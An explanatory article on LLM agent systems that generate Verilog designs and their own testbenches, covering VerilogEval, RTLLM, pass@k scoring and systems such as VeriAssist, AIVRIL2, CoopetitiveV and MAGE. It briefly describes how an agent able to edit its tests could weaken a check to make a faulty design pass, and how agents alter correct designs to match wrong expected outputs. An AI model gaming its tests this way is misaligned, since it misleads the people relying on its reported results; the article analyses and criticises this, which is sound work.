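# Self-generated testbenches in multi-agent RTL design systems, 2024 to 2025

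## Background: RTL, testbenches and how generated designs are graded

A multi-agent RTL design system is a group of language-model agents that turn a written description into a digital circuit. One agent writes the circuit in a hardware description language, usually Verilog, and another writes a simulation program to test it. If the circuit fails, an agent repairs it and the system runs the tests again. The simulation program is a self-generated testbench, meaning that the same system wrote the circuit, the tests and the expected results. Research groups began to publish such systems in 2024.

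Pinckney, Batten and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting VerilogEval*, measured a pass rate of about 63% for GPT-4o, then among the best models, when it answered each problem of a standard benchmark in a single call with no testing or repair. They also listed two early agent systems, VerilogCoder and MAGE, with published rates of 94% and 95% on the same benchmark. How meaningful those percentages are depends on both the tests the agents worked with and the tests used to grade the final circuit.

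### Registers, clocks and code that compiles

Engineers usually describe what a digital circuit does at the register-transfer level (RTL). Software tools turn this description into logic gates and then into a physical layout.

A register stores a few bits. A clock is a signal that alternates between 0 and 1 at a steady rate, and one full alternation is a clock cycle. On each rising edge of the clock, a register takes in the value at its input and keeps it until the next rising edge. Combinational logic (adders, comparators, selectors) sits between the registers, and its outputs depend only on its current inputs. RTL code describes the registers and the logic that computes their next values.

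One worked example in Pinckney and colleagues' prompts shows why timing matters. The circuit stores an 8-bit input in a register and outputs the stored value plus one. If a reset has set the register to 0 and the inputs in the next three cycles are 5, 9 and 2, the correct outputs are 1, 6 and 10, because each input affects the output one cycle later. A design that omits the register and adds one directly to the input outputs 6, 10 and 3. This version is legal Verilog and its arithmetic is right, but every result arrives a cycle early, so a connected circuit designed for the delay will read the wrong number.

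A compiler cannot catch this, because it checks whether the code obeys the rules of the language, for instance that every signal is declared and every module has an end, and has no information about what the circuit is for. *RTLLM* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows a 32-bit adder written by GPT-3.5 that had correct syntax but gave wrong sums because it mishandled the carry. In the tests by Pinckney and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B had to write a circuit that counts the 1s in a three-bit input. With one worked example in its prompt, it failed in five of twenty attempts, and all five failed designs compiled but counted wrongly.

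Resets cause a similar problem. A synchronous reset takes effect at the next clock edge, while an asynchronous one takes effect immediately. Both compile, and a test can distinguish them only if it asserts the reset between clock edges and checks the output before the next edge.

### What a testbench consists of

To find such errors, engineers simulate the circuit with a simulator, a program that computes the value of each signal step by step. The code that runs the simulation is the testbench, and the module it tests is the design under test. The testbench never becomes hardware. In *VERILOG 5*, a course handout from the University of California, Davis, Baas tells students that pretty much any code is acceptable in a testbench, including delay statements that the course forbids in code describing the hardware itself.

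A testbench has three parts. The stimulus is the series of input values. The oracle supplies the expected outputs, and the comparison checks the actual outputs against them. Some papers instead divide the testbench into a driver, which applies the stimulus, and a checker, which contains the oracle and the comparison.

A two-input multiplexer is a small example of all this. It has two data inputs, *a* and *b*, and a select input, *sel*. Its specification is to output *a* when *sel* is 0 and *b* when *sel* is 1. Each input is one bit, so there are eight possible input combinations, and each is a test vector. The table gives the expected output for each vector and the outputs of two faulty designs. The first outputs *b* when *sel* is 0 and *a* when *sel* is 1. The second ignores *b* and outputs the exclusive-or of *a* and *sel*, which is 1 when the two differ.

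| sel | a | b | Expected | Swapped selection | a exclusive-or sel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) |

Only the full set of eight vectors rules out every wrong design. If the tester uses only the four in which *a* and *b* differ, the swapped design fails every one, but the exclusive-or design passes them all. If the tester uses only the four in which *a* and *b* are equal, the swapped design passes. Eight vectors are enough only because this circuit is tiny and has no registers.

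The oracle is the part that carries the specification. Anyone can list the eight input combinations without knowing what a multiplexer is, and the comparison is a plain check for equality. Only the "Expected" column depends on the sentence about *sel*. Suppose its author misreads that sentence and takes *sel* = 0 to mean *b*. The column then becomes identical to the "Swapped selection" column, and the testbench rejects a correct multiplexer on four vectors while it accepts the swapped one on all eight. Further vectors do not help, since the oracle gets those wrong as well. (In larger circuits the specification also guides the choice of stimulus, because someone has to know which situations are worth trying.)

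An oracle can be a table like the one above, a formula, a reference model or a reference design. A reference model is a separate program, often written in Python, that predicts the outputs cycle by cycle. A reference design is a circuit already known to be correct that runs alongside the design under test and receives the same inputs.

Exhaustive testing soon becomes impossible. One benchmark problem uses the same multiplexer with 100-bit data inputs, which gives 201 input bits and about 3 × 10^60 combinations. The benchmark's testbench applies two fixed numbers while it switches *sel* back and forth, then applies 100 sets of random values. These tests would catch swapped inputs immediately, but they would almost certainly miss a design that failed only when all 100 bits of *a* were 1.

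In formal equivalence checking, a solver either proves that two designs give the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs, not just a sample, or produces a sequence on which they differ. It still needs a trusted second design to compare against, and a large circuit can have more possible states than the solver can search.

### VerilogEval and RTLLM

Most papers on generated RTL report results on VerilogEval and RTLLM, two public benchmarks that *LLM-FSM* (2026) calls the most widely used. For each problem, both supply a reference testbench, which papers often call the golden testbench.

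*VerilogEval* (Liu, Pinckney and colleagues, 2023) contains 156 problems from HDLBits, a teaching website of Verilog exercises. The problems range from single gates to finite-state machines, which are circuits that move between a fixed set of states in response to their inputs. Every answer is one self-contained module, so the benchmark does not test whether a model can build a large design from smaller ones.

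Many of the original exercises relied on pictures, so for the human-written set the researchers turned circuit diagrams, waveforms and state diagrams into text by hand. They also settled points the website had left open, such as whether a reset is synchronous. For a second set, GPT-3.5 described the reference code, and the researchers kept only the 143 descriptions from which a language model could produce at least one passing design. These descriptions tend to follow the code line by line and are less like what a designer would receive than the human-written ones. The researchers also could not rule out errors in the machine-written set.

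Version 2, by Pinckney and colleagues, keeps the 156 human-written problems and offers them in two formats. In code completion, the original format, the prompt is a Verilog comment followed by the module's first lines, which declare its inputs and outputs. In specification-to-RTL, the prompt describes the inputs and outputs in prose and the model writes the whole module. Version 2 also revises the description or testbench of 14 problems.

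The format affects the score. Without a worked example in the prompt, GPT-4's pass rate was 41.6% in code completion and 31.7% in specification-to-RTL. With one example, the rates were 50.1% and 51.4%. Two papers' "VerilogEval" results may therefore measure different things, even for the same model.

RTLLM contains fewer and mostly larger circuits. Lu and colleagues published 30 circuits, with reference designs that averaged 86 lines of code. The longest, a simplified processor, has 518. *OpenLLM-RTL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) extended the collection to 50 as RTLLM 2.0 and sorted it into arithmetic, memory, control and miscellaneous modules. Nineteen are arithmetic modules, such as adders, multipliers and dividers. The rest include counters, buffers, a traffic-light controller and a calendar.

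Each RTLLM problem has three files: a plain-language description, a testbench, and a correct design by a human engineer. The testbench pairs input values with the correct output values. VerilogEval instead computes the expected outputs during simulation by running a reference design. In the first version of VerilogEval, the reference design is in the testbench file, so anyone who can read the testbench can also read a solution.

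### From an answer to a score

Grading on VerilogEval is automatic and goes as follows.

1. A script sends the problem to the model or agent system and extracts the Verilog module from the reply.
2. Icarus Verilog, an open-source simulator, compiles the module together with the reference design and the testbench. If compilation fails, the answer fails.
3. The testbench feeds the same inputs to both designs. It mixes hand-picked patterns with random ones and runs for anything from a few hundred clock cycles to several thousand.
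4. The testbench compares the outputs, at clock edges for circuits with registers and at every change of input for purely combinational ones, and counts the mismatches.
5. The answer passes if the simulation finishes in the allowed time without a single mismatch.

The comparison's treatment of X, Verilog's value for "unknown", matters for anyone who writes an oracle. Where the reference design outputs X, the testbench accepts any value from the design under test, which is how the benchmark handles cases the specification leaves open. But an X from the design under test matches only an X from the reference design.

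There is no partial credit, so a trivial mistake can fail a whole design. In one experiment by Pinckney and colleagues, Llama 3 70B copied an input name from the worked example in its prompt instead of using the name in the problem. The testbench could not connect to the circuit, so all twenty attempts failed.

RTLLM uses a similar procedure with three goals in order. First, the code must pass through a synthesis tool, which turns RTL into gates, without syntax errors. Second, it must pass every case in the testbench, and this is the goal that a functional pass rate refers to. The third goal concerns the speed, power consumption and area of the resulting circuit. Lu and colleagues caution in the original paper that a design that passes every case is not necessarily fully correct. The same is true for any reference testbench that tests only a sample of the possible inputs.

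Language models usually give different answers to the same prompt, so one attempt per problem is a noisy measurement. The standard measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* answers passes. To estimate it, the evaluator collects *n* answers to a problem, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and counts the number *c* that pass. Then:

pass@k = the average over all problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

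Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *m*. The fraction is the chance that *k* answers, drawn at random from the *n*, are all failures.

On the counting problem, 13 of Llama 3 70B's 20 answers passed when the prompt included one worked example. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − C(7, 1)/C(20, 1) = 1 − 7/20 = 0.65, which is the share of answers that passed. For k = 5 it gives 1 − 21/15,504, or about 0.999. The same model's score can therefore be mediocre or nearly perfect, depending on *k*. On another problem, which asked for eight one-bit registers, only one of its 20 answers passed, so its pass@1 was 0.05. If the benchmark consisted of these two problems, the overall pass@1 would be the average of 0.65 and 0.05, or 0.35.

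Pass@1 is the relevant figure for a designer who wants one usable circuit, and papers on agent systems usually report it. It counts only the system's final answer, however many drafts the agents wrote and discarded. Small differences in pass@1 deserve little weight. When a system answers each VerilogEval problem once, one problem is worth 0.64 percentage points, so the gap between VerilogCoder's 94% and MAGE's 95% is one or two problems. On RTLLM 2.0, one design is worth two percentage points.

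### Why an agent system needs tests of its own

Simulating circuits of this size takes very little time. A sample log in the instructions for NVlabs' *verilog eval*, the benchmark's public code, shows a run that graded 3,120 answers, twenty for each problem, in 32 seconds. An agent system can therefore test and repair a design many times, and the obvious test to use would be the benchmark's own. Some published systems had access to it while generating their designs.

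An engineer designing a new circuit has no reference testbench like VerilogEval's, because such a testbench contains a correct version of the circuit, which the engineer has yet to design. Even finished circuits often lack tests. *RTL-BenchLS* (2026) notes that the Verilog designs in open-source repositories come without matching specifications or testbenches. In industry, people write the tests for each project, at great expense. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 industry study in which chip projects had, on average, a peak of more than 14 verification engineers and about 12 designers. The designers themselves spent about half their time on verification.

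The specification is available from the start. Xu, Li and Schlichtmann (2026), in *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design*, describe current practice as a loop of generation, testing and repair in which language models derive both the circuit and its testbench from that specification. The expected outputs therefore come from a model's reading of the same text used to generate the design.

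## The first loops: one testbench, repeated repair of the design

In *Towards LLM-Powered Verilog RTL Assistant*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024) described VeriAssist, an early system that tests and repairs its own designs. A control program prompts one language model to act as designer, tester and debugger in turn, without separate agents. Later in 2024, AIVRIL and its successor AIVRIL2 gave these jobs to different agents, and AIVRIL2 added a rule that the testbench may not change once repair begins.

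### VeriAssist: one model in every role

VeriAssist takes as input a plain-language description of the circuit and the Verilog lines that declare its inputs and outputs. One of the published examples is a 4-bit multiplier that stores intermediate results in two levels of registers.

1. The control program puts a fixed instruction in front of the description. It tells the model to act as a professional Verilog designer and to reason through the problem before writing code.
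2. The model writes a plan and then the RTL.
3. The Icarus Verilog simulator compiles the code. If compilation fails, the model receives the error log, for instance a message that line 17 of a file uses an unknown module type, and rewrites the code until it compiles.
4. If no valid testbench exists, the model writes one. It then walks through the RTL by hand: it takes a test case, works out how each signal changes from one time step to the next, and revises the code if necessary.
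5. The simulator runs the testbench. For a failed case the model receives a line such as "Test failed: input 4, 5; expect 9, but got 1". The prompt asks it to trace the code with a failing input, find the error and fix it.
6. The loop ends when the RTL passes or after 20 iterations. VeriAssist then returns the best version it has found, along with the testbench.

One simulation took about a second, and the whole process took about two minutes per design.

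The walk-through in step 4 is only the model's prediction of what the circuit would do, and it can be wrong. In the multiplier example, the model places the first inputs at 110 nanoseconds, but the delays in the testbench it has just written put them at 120. Huang and colleagues therefore also run a real simulator.

The prompt also asks for a testbench "based on the generated RTL code", so the model can copy a mistake from that code into the expected outputs, even though the original description is still in the conversation.

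Huang and colleagues tested VeriAssist with three models on VerilogEval and on a 29-design release of RTLLM. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, measured by pass@1 for VerilogEval and by pass@5, an easier standard, for RTLLM.

| System | VerilogEval, machine-written | VerilogEval, human-written | RTLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 46.7 | 26.7 | 37.9 |
| GPT-3.5 with VeriAssist | 55.3 | 34.4 | 48.3 |
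| Claude 3 Sonnet alone | 55.3 | 34.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet with VeriAssist | 63.8 | 41.6 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4 alone | 60.0 | 43.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4, testbench and walk-through only | 63.8 | 48.3 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4, simulator feedback only | 62.5 | 47.1 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4 with VeriAssist | 67.5 | 50.5 | 75.9 |

The gains are consistent but modest. On RTLLM, ten percentage points is three designs, and each of the three models gained exactly three.

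In a separate comparison of hardware use, Huang and colleagues took one circuit from GPT-4 alone and one from GPT-4 with VeriAssist for each RTLLM design. GPT-4 alone got 14 designs right, and VeriAssist got 22. The eight additional designs were four multipliers, a 32-bit adder, a state machine, a calendar and a traffic-light controller. Both dividers, an arithmetic logic unit and a buffer between two clock domains still failed. A circuit that passed the tests could still be inefficient. VeriAssist's memory block worked but used 1,464 of the programmable chip's logic modules, while the human engineer's version used 79.

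The two "only" rows in the table come from an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see how much each contributes. With the walk-through alone, GPT-4 wrote a testbench and traced its code but received no simulator results. With feedback alone, it revised the code using simulator messages and a correction prompt that included an instruction to trace the failed cases. The results were almost the same. The gap of 1.2 percentage points on the human-written problems is about two problems.

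GPT-4 gained about as much from tracing its code without simulator results as from correcting it with them. Huang and colleagues think tracing gives the model a deeper understanding of the task. But any second look at the code might have helped, and the ablation has no version in which GPT-4 reviews its code without a testbench. The simulator feedback may also have had an advantage, because VeriAssist uses a valid testbench where one exists and both benchmarks supply one.

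Huang and colleagues also repeated the experiment five times with differently worded prompts. The pass@5 scores had a standard deviation below 0.01 on both parts of VerilogEval. For RTLLM, they report a standard deviation of 0.289 around a mean of 0.752. The 0.289 is probably a misprint, because they describe the scores as very stable.

### The audit of 29 testbenches

VeriAssist's testbenches were a by-product, but Huang and colleagues checked by hand all 29 that it wrote for RTLLM.

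| Quality of the testbench | Testbenches | With correct RTL | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct, including timing | 11 | 10 | 91% |
| Correct inputs and expected outputs, but other bugs | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| Incorrect inputs and expected outputs | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| All | 29 | 22 | 76% |

The other 18 testbenches all had errors, yet 12 of them came with correct RTL.

Huang and colleagues conclude that a high-quality testbench leads to correct RTL. The pattern is consistent with that, but also with other explanations. A simple circuit is easy to design and easy to test, so simplicity may explain why both files are correct. The design could also affect the quality of the testbench, since the prompt asks the model to base the tests on the RTL. And the top and bottom groups contain only four wrong designs, so a split this uneven would occur about one time in ten even if testbench quality made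 no difference.

The audit also covers only the final RTL and doesn't record whether the first draft was already correct. GPT-4 alone solved 19 of the 29 designs when it had five attempts at each, so many of the 22 correct designs may have been correct without any help from their testbenches. The wrong expected outputs that came with three of these designs can't have made them correct, because a loop that enforced those outputs would have rejected the designs. To measure a testbench's effect properly, an experimenter would have to give the model the same faulty design twice, once with a good testbench and once with a bad one, and compare the repairs.

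The audit is stronger evidence about the testbenches themselves. Only 38% were "fully correct", and about a fifth had wrong expected outputs. "Fully correct" means only that the tests were accurate, and an accurate testbench can still miss most faults.

### AIVRIL and AIVRIL2: separate agents and a fixed testbench

ul Islam, Sami and colleagues (2024), in *AIVRIL*, divided the work between two agents. The Code Agent writes the RTL and the testbench, after asking the user questions if the request is vague. The Review Agent reads the output of the compiler and simulator and tells the Code Agent what to fix.

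The system has two loops. In the syntax loop, the agents revise the code until it compiles. In the functional loop, a simulator runs the design and another tool measures coverage, the share of the design that the tests exercise. The Review Agent turns failed checks and untested parts into instructions for the next version, and the loop repeats until coverage reaches a threshold, which ul Islam and colleagues set at 90%.

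AIVRIL was tested with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B on the human-written VerilogEval problems, and the results were graded with the benchmark's testbenches. Most of the improvement came from the syntax loop, which uses compiler feedback, rather than the functional loop, which uses the self-generated tests. GPT-4o's first drafts contained 389 syntax errors, and the syntax loop removed all of them. That alone raised GPT-4o's pass@1 by 21.2% over its baseline, and the functional loop brought the total gain to 23.2%. The functional loop raised the gain from about 11% to 16% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from about 12% to 16.5% for Llama 3 70B.

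The abstract also reports an 88.46% success rate "in meeting verification objectives". This is the share of problems on which the tests reached the coverage target, though it is easily mistaken for the share of correct designs. A testbench can reach full coverage and still have wrong expected outputs. In the multiplexer example, the eight vectors exercise the whole circuit even if whoever wrote the expected outputs read *sel* backwards.

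Two months later, ul Islam, Sami and colleagues (2024) presented AIVRIL2 in *EDA-Aware RTL Generation with Large Language Models*. They had found that writing the RTL and the testbench at the same time complicated the process, so the new system finishes the testbench first. In their worked example, the user wants a circuit that sets an output called *shift_ena* to 1 for four clock cycles after a reset, then to 0 until the next reset.

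1. The Code Agent reads the description and writes a testbench with a message for each failed check. The Review Agent makes sure that it compiles.
2. The Code Agent receives the testbench and the description and writes the RTL. The prompt asks for a design that passes every check in the testbench and, "additionally", follows the description.
3. The Review Agent handles any syntax errors. The example has none.
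4. The simulator runs the design. The first draft counts clock cycles but never switches the output off, so the log reports that *shift_ena* should be 0 after four cycles.
5. A new agent, the Verification Agent, receives the testbench, the RTL and the log. Its prompt asks for steps to update the RTL. The Code Agent follows the advice and adds a line that sets the output to 0 once the counter reaches 3.
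6. The simulator runs the same testbench again, and this time the design passes. If it had failed, the loop would have continued up to a maximum number of rounds.

The testbench "remains unchanged" through all of these rounds, and this is the frozen-testbench rule.

On the human-written VerilogEval problems, AIVRIL2 raised pass@1 from 60.2% to 77% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 51.3% to 72.4% with GPT-4o, and from 37.8% to 55.1% with Llama 3 70B. Its best result in VHDL, another hardware description language, was 66%. With Claude and Verilog, the system averaged two rounds of syntax repair and three of functional repair, and took about twice as long as a single call.

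AIVRIL2 improves on Claude alone by a factor of 1.3. The 3.4-fold improvement over earlier methods reported in its abstract is relative to ChipNeMo-13B, a small model specialised for chip design that scored 22.4% with no repair loop. AIVRIL2's best result is almost ten percentage points above the first AIVRIL's 67.3%. Some of that gain may come from finalising the testbench in advance, but AIVRIL2 also has an extra agent and different prompts.

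### What freezing buys and what it costs

If a design fails its testbench and the loop lets the model change both, weakening the test may be the easiest way to get a pass. In the *shift_ena* example, deleting the check for 0 would have made the faulty first draft pass. Freezing the testbench prevents this because the model can then change only the design.

Freezing the testbench also makes the rounds comparable, since a fall from ten failures to four is progress only if the tests have stayed the same. Later systems use such comparisons to undo bad repairs. The debugger in *VeriTrace* (2026) keeps an edit only if the number of output mismatches falls, and otherwise restores the previous version. This rule matters because registers carry values from one cycle to the next, so an edit that removes one mismatch can cause others. *RTLDetective* (2026) describes a similar safeguard, which scores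 each repaired version by whether it compiles and how many tests it passes.

The drawback is that the loop never corrects a wrong expected value in the testbench. Suppose AIVRIL2's testbench had expected *shift_ena* to drop after three cycles. A correct first draft would fail. The Verification Agent is prompted only for changes to the RTL, so it would probably advise stopping the counter one cycle earlier. The revised circuit would pass every test, and the loop would end having broken a correct design. A rule that keeps edits when mismatches fall would make this worse, because it would keep the faulty edit and reject any edit that undid it.

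*VHDLSuite* (2026) documents a case in which the first version of the design was correct and the system had to repair its testbench instead. The circuit was a 64-bit Johnson counter, a register that shifts by one place each cycle and fills the gap with the inverse of the bit that dropped out. Over four rounds, the system left the counter unchanged and edited only the testbench, and the number of mismatches fell from four to zero. One edit changed the timing of the inputs, and another corrected an expected value that the model had got wrong. If the testbench had been frozen, the system would have sent a correct counter back for repair. A single case can't show how often such edits fix a test and how often they hide a fault in the design.

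The systems also differ in what the model can see when it writes the tests. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) presents VeriRefine, whose testbench generator receives only the description, so a faulty draft of the design cannot bias the tests. VeriAssist's prompt allows this bias. AIVRIL2 prevents it by writing the tests before any design exists, but its Code Agent then writes the RTL to satisfy those tests, so their errors can carry over into the design. None of these arrangements helps if the model misreads the description in the same way when writing the tests and the design.

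### PromptV and CoopetitiveV: repairing both sides

In *PromptV*, Mi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) let the testbench change along with the design. They had noticed that a single agent asked to correct its own code sometimes repeated its earlier answer, mistakes included, so they divided the work. One agent writes the RTL, and an existing tool, AutoBench, generates the testbench. If the simulation fails, a "teacher" agent analyses the errors and writes one set of corrections for the code and another for the testbench. A separate "learner" agent applies each set, and the simulator tests the new pair. If the code still fails after three rounds, the system generates a new design with the error messages in the prompt.

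In *CoopetitiveV*, Mi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) renamed the system and added a "prosecutor" agent. Previously, the learners assumed the teacher's advice was right and applied it even when it was wrong or incomplete. From the second round on, the prosecutor now scores the advice and improves it before the learners receive it.

Mi and colleagues argue that separate learners can edit the design and testbench files without interfering with each other. But the test passes whenever the files match, even if both are wrong. Suppose a circuit switches an output off after five cycles and the testbench checks for four. Changing either file to match the other produces a pass, even if the changed file was the correct one. If both learners make the change, the circuit takes four cycles, the testbench checks for five, and the test still fails. The system depends on the teacher to identify which file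 is wrong, and Mi and colleagues do not report how often it did so correctly.

PromptV and CoopetitiveV score much higher than VeriAssist. On the human-written VerilogEval problems, where GPT-4 alone scored 43.5%, VeriAssist reached a pass@1 of 50.5%, PromptV 80.4% and CoopetitiveV 89.3%, all with GPT-4. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CoopetitiveV reached 94.9%. It's hard to say where the difference comes from, because Mi and colleagues tested only the prosecutor separately. They report that it improved GPT-3.5's scores on these problems. However, PromptV, which has no prosecutor, and CoopetitiveV, which has one, have identical published GPT-3.5 results of 49.2% for pass@1, 88.3% for pass@5 and 96.4% for pass@10.

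Those GPT-3.5 results also show the limits of a loop that cannot evaluate its own output. In ten attempts, the system solved nearly every problem at least once, but about half of the individual attempts were wrong. An engineer without a reference testbench would not know which of the ten designs to keep.

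## MAGE: separate agents for testbench, design, judging and debugging

MAGE, an open-source system from the University of California San Diego, writes several designs for a circuit, runs them through its own tests without a reference testbench, and keeps the one that fails the fewest checks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues presented it in *MAGE* (December 2024) and reported that it solved 95.7% of the problems in VerilogEval version 2.

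MAGE restricts testbench changes less than AIVRIL2, which never edits its testbench once repair begins, and more than PromptV, which can edit both the testbench and the design in every round. In MAGE, the judge agent can have a new testbench generated early on, but the later steps change only the design.

### Four agents and five steps

MAGE has a testbench agent, an RTL agent, a judge agent and a debug agent, each with its own conversation history. Zhao and colleagues separate the agents for two reasons. Testbenches and hardware descriptions are different kinds of code, and an agent that keeps switching between them builds up a long, mixed conversation. The design can also bias tests that a model writes in the same conversation. They criticise the first AIVRIL because its Code Agent writes both the testbench and the RTL.

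1. The testbench agent reads the specification and writes a testbench that prints a text waveform. Engineers usually view a waveform as a graph of signals over time, which a language model cannot easily use. MAGE's version is a log with the inputs, the outputs and the result of each check. (If a reference testbench is available, the agent receives that too.)
2. The RTL agent reads the specification and the new testbench, and writes a first design. It gets up to five attempts to fix syntax errors, as does the debug agent later.
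3. The simulator runs the design. If the design fails, the judge agent examines the testbench, and if it considers the testbench incorrect, MAGE generates a new one.
4. The RTL agent writes several more designs. The judge runs each of them through the testbench, scores them and ranks them.
5. The debug agent repairs the best designs with the help of the text waveform. After each repair, MAGE runs the simulation again and either accepts the new version or goes back to the old one.

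The paper introduces step 4, in which MAGE samples more designs, with the words "If the RTL code is deemed correct". This appears to be a slip, because taken literally it means that MAGE would write more designs only once it had a correct one. The intended condition is almost certainly that the *testbench* is deemed correct and the design still fails it. The caption of a plot about this step leaves out the problems that "directly passed before Step 4", so a design that passes must skip it. Step 5 is for candidates that "still" have errors, which implies earlier errors. In the overview diagram, sampling comes straight after the judge's decision about the testbench.

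The judge examines the testbench only after a failure, so if the first design passes a faulty testbench, MAGE returns that design without further checks. Such a false pass is plausible because the RTL agent, like AIVRIL2's Code Agent, has the testbench in its prompt when it writes the circuit.

Zhao and colleagues do not report how often the judge was right. The judge is also a language model reading the same specification. Researchers tried other ways to decide whether to trust a testbench in later systems.

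### Scoring and choosing the candidates

Step 4 depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses each next piece of text. At 0, the model nearly always chooses the most likely continuation, so repeated calls produce almost the same design. At 0.85, the value MAGE uses, the designs differ more and include more bad ones. Earlier studies had found that high temperatures made generated RTL worse. Zhao and colleagues argue that the extra variety becomes useful once the system can pick the best candidate early and discard the rest.

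The score of a candidate *r* is:

s(r) = 1 − m(r) / tc(r)

Here m(r) is the number of mismatches between actual and expected outputs, and tc(r) is the total number of checks. If a testbench makes 200 checks and a candidate fails 14, its score is 1 − 14/200 = 0.93. Three other candidates that fail 36, 64 and 98 checks score 0.82, 0.68 and 0.51.

MAGE then keeps the K candidates with the highest scores. With K = 2, it sends the candidates scoring 0.93 and 0.82 to the debug agent and drops the other two.

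In each round, the debug agent produces one new version D(r) of each remaining candidate, and MAGE keeps whichever of the two scores higher:

r_next = the higher-scoring of D(r) and r

If the first attempt to repair the 0.93 candidate produces a version with 20 mismatches, that version scores 0.90 and MAGE goes back to the original. If the next attempt leaves only 6 mismatches, the new version scores 0.97 and replaces its parent. The formula does not specify what happens in a tie. MAGE compares each new version only with its parent, so it keeps the 0.82 candidate even while the other scores much higher. This is useful if the higher-scoring candidate has a fault that the debug agent cannot find. The process stops when any candidate scores 1 or the system reaches its round limit.

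The score depends on how many checks a design fails, which can be a poor guide to how hard the design is to repair. For a circuit with a single output bit, a design that is correct except that it inverts this bit fails every check and scores 0, although deleting one character would fix it. A design that always outputs 0 would score about 0.5 if the correct output is 0 half the time, but it contains nothing worth keeping. The replacement rule also gives no credit for repairing one of two faults that make the same checks fail, because the score doesn't change until the agent repairs both.

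Zhao and colleagues support the sampling step with two comparisons. In the first, the best design generated at a temperature of 0.85 had fewer mismatches on most problems than the design generated at a temperature of 0. But the high-temperature setting used 20 samples and the low-temperature setting used one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of temperature. In the second, scores without sampling were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, while the scores of the best sampled candidates were concentrated near 1. Some improvement is expected whenever a system picks the highest of several scores, but the size of this improvement shows that drafts for the same problem vary a great deal. If every draft failed the same checks, picking the best would achieve nothing.

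### The state checkpoint

A simulation can produce thousands of lines of output, and the debug agent needs the part that reveals the fault. MAGE's answer is the state checkpoint. It first finds the earliest clock edge at which the design's output differs from the expected output:

t_m = min { t ≥ 0 : O_DUT(t) ≠ O_exp(t) }

O_DUT(t) is the output of the design under test at time *t*, and O_exp(t) is the expected output. MAGE then extracts a window of the log that ends at this edge and starts L_W edges earlier, or at time 0 if fewer than L_W edges precede the mismatch. The debug agent receives the inputs, actual outputs and expected outputs for every edge in the window.

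The earliest mismatch is usually the most informative, because one fault can cause hundreds of later errors. The preceding edges matter too, since the cause often lies a few cycles before the first visible symptom. Take a counter that should run from 0 to 9 and start again, and suppose that a draft has no instruction to start again. With L_W = 3, the window would look like this:

| Clock edge | Reset input | Actual output | Expected output |
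|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Four lines are enough to identify the fault. If the agent were told only that the output had 190 mismatches, the first at edge 10, it would have to work out the rest. However, a fixed window can be too short. If a design stores a wrong number at edge 3 and first uses it at edge 40, the window will not contain the cause. Despite the name "state checkpoint", the window as Zhao and colleagues define it contains only inputs and outputs, so the agent has to infer the values of the internal registers from the code.

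Zhao and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with one VerilogEval problem. The circuit computes a four-bit value, *mux_in*, from two inputs, *c* and *d*. Its lowest bit should be 1 whenever at least one input is 1, but the draft set it to 0 when both were 1. Without the checkpoint, the log showed only that *mux_in* had 11 mismatches, the first at time 50. The debug agent added the missing case to the wrong bit, and the simulation failed again. With the checkpoint, the log also showed the inputs (both 1), the actual output (1000) and the expected output (1001), which differ only in the lowest bit. The agent added the missing case to that bit, and the design passed.

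The example shows why the extra information helps, but it is a single case. Zhao and colleagues did not run the whole benchmark without the checkpoint, so the checkpoint's contribution to the pass rate is unknown.

### How a wrong expected value misdirects the debugger

Like AIVRIL2, MAGE can break a correct design to satisfy a wrong expected value. Suppose, in the *mux_in* example, that the draft is correct but the testbench agent has misread the specification and set the expected value to 1000 when both inputs are 1. The judge has also missed the error, so MAGE proceeds to steps 4 and 5.

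The log now shows inputs of 1 and 1, an actual output of 1001 and an expected output of 1000. This level of detail helped the debug agent before, but here it directs the agent to correct code. The agent removes the case in which both inputs are 1 from the lowest bit, which reproduces the faulty draft from the paper's example. If 14 of 200 checks use these inputs, the score rises from 0.93 to 1. The replacement rule accepts the new version, and MAGE stops and returns it.

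The debug agent might notice the error if it compared the expected value with the specification. But Zhao and colleagues list its inputs as the window, the testbench and the previous code, not the specification.

A wrong expected value early in a simulation also hides real faults that occur later. MAGE places the window at the first mismatch, so if the expected value at edge 2 is wrong, the window goes to edge 2 even if the design has a real fault at edge 50. The debug agent will not see the real fault until it has changed the design to match the wrong value.

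Sampling more candidates raises the chance of finding one that matches the testbench, which helps when the testbench is right but can make things worse when it is wrong. A correct candidate scores 0.93 against this testbench, while a candidate based on the same misreading scores 1 and is selected immediately. If one draft in five contains the misreading and the drafts are independent, the chance of at least one such candidate is 1 − 0.8^4, or about 59%, among four drafts and nearly 99% among twenty.

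*QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found errors of this kind in testbenches that the language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote for Verilog code from GitHub. The original code served as the reference, yet 7.6% of the testbenches rejected it. MAGE's testbench agent has a harder task because it works from a description, but it used a different model and the judge can correct some of its errors.

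### The results, and which testbench produced them

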